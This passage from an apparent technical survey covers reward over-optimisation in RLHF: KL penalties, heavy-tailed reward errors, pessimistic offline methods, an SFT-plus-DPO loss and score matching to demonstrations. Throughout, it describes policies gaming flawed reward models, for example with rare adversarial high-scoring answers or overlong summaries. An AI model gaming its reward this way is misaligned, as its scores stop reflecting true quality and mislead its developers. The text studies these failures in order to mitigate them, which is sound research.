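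Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under it, only actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even if the reference policy is a perfect demonstrator. They propose keeping the KL penalty but using a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is among those models, a policy is at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to this reference. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. How to approximate such a reference for a large language model is an open question.

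### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* another way for a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. It depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the reward error on the reference policy's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. A new policy gives answers with errors above 10,000 once in every 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference policy. If the errors are instead above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00015. Almost all the new policy's answers are unchanged, so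 their true quality can't have improved much. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, an increase of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

When the reward is heavy-tailed, Z(x) in the closed form is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy's reward can then grow without limit while its KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero and its true value, if light-tailed, stays no better than the reference model's. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, weakening the penalty raises the true value, without limit if that value is unbounded.

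The reward models tested looked light-tailed. On answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found an example that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

The heavy-tailed result may matter less in practice for three reasons. A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and can be heavy-tailed only approximately. A developer can also clip the reward, though this distorts the true reward if it has extreme values. Finally, the low-KL policies are only one of many families that score well, so training may not find them.

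Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, but answers with very high scores mostly have modest true values and large errors. As the scores rise, the average true value of these answers tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but answers with a true value near 1 dominate because they need the smallest error to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues think real errors depend on true value, and suggest this is why other researchers found over-optimisation in ordinary reward models.

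### Optimising the worst plausible reward

A pessimistic developer considers every reward function consistent with the data, rather than a single best estimate, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Suppose the data place the reward for the apology, including its bonus, between 2.8 and 3.2, the reward for the brush-off between 1.8 and 2.2, and the reward for the hospital story between 0 and 3.5. The worst cases are 2.8, 1.8 and 0, so the developer trains the model to apologise.

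Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that their algorithm approaches imitation when the data are narrow. It estimates each action's reward from recorded outcomes, subtracts a margin for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest result. An action that never appears in the data gets the lowest possible value, so if the data come only from an expert who always takes the same action, the algorithm copies the expert.

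They measure the data by C*, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. Pure data from an optimal expert have C* = 1. For a contextual bandit with S prompts and N recorded answers, the loss is at most of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

up to logarithmic factors. With 100 prompts and 10,000 answers, this is 0.01 for C* = 1, the rate of behavioural cloning, and 0.11 for C* = 2. When there are at least two prompts, no method can do better across the whole range.

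With a single state, copying can be better than pessimism. If the best action makes up more than half the data, choosing the most frequent action has an expected loss that falls exponentially with the dataset size N, while the guaranteed bound on the pessimistic method's loss falls only as 1/√N. The guarantee that the pessimistic method matches imitation also covers only returns, so the method may not reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. If a demonstrator varies between two equally good answers, the pessimistic method picks whichever has the higher lower bound.

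Pessimism can still help when there is a KL penalty. Liu proves that the plug-in method, which treats estimated rewards as correct, can lose a constant fraction of the possible return when β is small and many actions appear only rarely in the data. For example, suppose the reference policy gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 rare answers. The common answer earns 0.9 on average. Each rare answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and appears once in the data. About 500 rare answers will then have an estimated reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the plug-in method gives these answers 58% of the time and earns an average of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the true optimum. A pessimistic method avoids this by subtracting a large margin from any estimate based on one observation.

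Liu also proves that a pessimistic method needs close to the smallest possible amount of data when β is at least 1.4 times the largest possible return. With deterministic transitions, a penalty this strong keeps the probability of every response to at most about twice its reference probability. For smaller β, the amount of data needed grows at the same rate once the data contain enough examples of every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits. That rate is close to the best possible if the target error is no larger than about β.

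Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply the idea to problems where the reward is unknown but an expert's behaviour is available. They consider all rewards, linear in given features, under which the expert is within ε of optimal. In one test, an expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a larger grid that also contained a fifth type. It favoured the same terrain as the expert and avoided the new type completely, because at least one of these rewards made that type harmful.

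In a pole-balancing task with two unfamiliar blocks, an agent that had seen one expert avoid the blue block stayed away from both blocks. After seeing a second expert pass the yellow block, it moved more freely on the yellow block's side. Pessimism can therefore make an agent avoid harmless behaviour just because no demonstration contains it.

Pessimism can also lead the agent away from the expert's behaviour. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If ε is 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, and the agent takes the bottom route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. Huang and colleagues intend this because they want a robust policy rather than a copy of the expert.

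Subtracting the expert's return from each route's return reverses the choice. The top route then scores 0 under every reward, while the bottom route scores −10 under the first reward. A developer who wants imitation should therefore judge policies by their worst-case return relative to the expert's.

### An SFT loss from a worst-case reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a relative worst case of this kind for language models. They start from human comparisons and a baseline policy, such as the source of the preferred responses. Their policy solves

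max over π, min over r of { η E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_b)] − ηβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + L(r) },

where y comes from π and y_b from the baseline. L(r) is the usual loss for fitting a reward to the comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner minimum looks for a reward that fits the comparisons well but makes the policy look bad next to the baseline.

This becomes a simple training loss in three steps:

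1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid under regularity conditions on the rewards, which a bounded class of linear rewards satisfies.
2. For each reward, insert the soft-optimal policy π_r. Its penalised reward is β log Z(x), which leaves η[β log Z(x) − r(x, y_b)] + L(r).
3. Replace r with β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Z(x) terms cancel.

The result, apart from a constant, is

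−ηβ log π_r(y_b|x) + L(β log(π_r/π_ref)).

The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline's responses and the second is the DPO loss. The bracket in step 2 is the loss of entropy-regularised IRL, with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. So if the baseline's responses are demonstrations, the method has the same form as AIHF, which fits one reward to demonstrations and comparisons together.

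Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adding an SFT loss to DPO with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so any policy that never gives b minimises it, including one that gives c half the time. With the SFT loss on a added, the only optimal policy is to always give a.

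Their theorem bounds how much less true reward the trained policy earns than any policy the comparisons cover. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is in the reward class and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. The bound shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons, but it also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is 14 for R = 1 and about 490 million for R = 10. Even with R = 1, good coverage and a reward class of modest complexity, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 takes roughly 600,000 comparisons.

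The theorem doesn't guarantee imitation of the baseline's responses. The SFT loss pulls towards those responses, but its weight, ηβ, falls as 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons, because the theorem sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N.

In experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, the added SFT loss kept the probability of the preferred responses well above its level under DPO. Quality improved less. With GPT-4 as judge, the combined loss beat DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so neither is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and barely changed for the second.

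### Matching the demonstration's score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model but remove the incentive to exceed the demonstration's score. If R(x, y) is the reward model's score and y_d the demonstration, an answer y earns

−[R(x, y) − R(x, y_d)]².

In the late-assignment example, the reward model scores the apology 1, the brush-off 2 and the hospital story 3.5. The new rewards are 0, −1 and −6.25, so the apology has the highest reward without any bonus, and overestimating the hospital story's score lowers its new reward.

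The experiments used movie reviews and summaries of forum posts. For the reviews, maximising a sentiment classifier's score without a penalty produced unnatural text. Score matching avoided this and succeeded at the task more often than SFT. A well-chosen KL penalty did about as well as score matching, but finding it took many training runs. The table gives the results for summaries, where another language model judged verbosity on a scale from 0 to 1.

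| Source of summaries | Reward-model score | Length in tokens | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.74 |
| Maximising the score, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.84 |
| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
| Matching the score and the length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |

Matching only the score produced summaries with almost exactly the demonstrations' average score but more than three times the length. This can happen because the reward model gives many different summaries the same score. Adding length as a second target fixed the length, much as refitting PARED's discriminator did, but each extra target removes only the difference it measures. Score matching also fails to detect an overrated answer if its inflated score happens to equal the demonstration's.

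Score matching has another weakness when the demonstrator's answers vary in score. Suppose the demonstrator gives answer A, which scores 1, 70% of the time and answer B, which scores 0, otherwise. Averaged over the demonstrations, the reward is −0.3 for A and −0.7 for B. An answer that scores 0.7 gets −0.21, the highest possible, because the average squared distance is smallest at the average score. The optimal model therefore always gives this answer, even though the demonstrator never does. The same bias towards the average score exists when each prompt has one demonstration, as in Rita and colleagues' data, because the model can't predict which answer the demonstrator would have chosen on a new prompt. For the summaries, the bias was evidently weak, since the spread of the model's scores closely matched that of the demonstrations.
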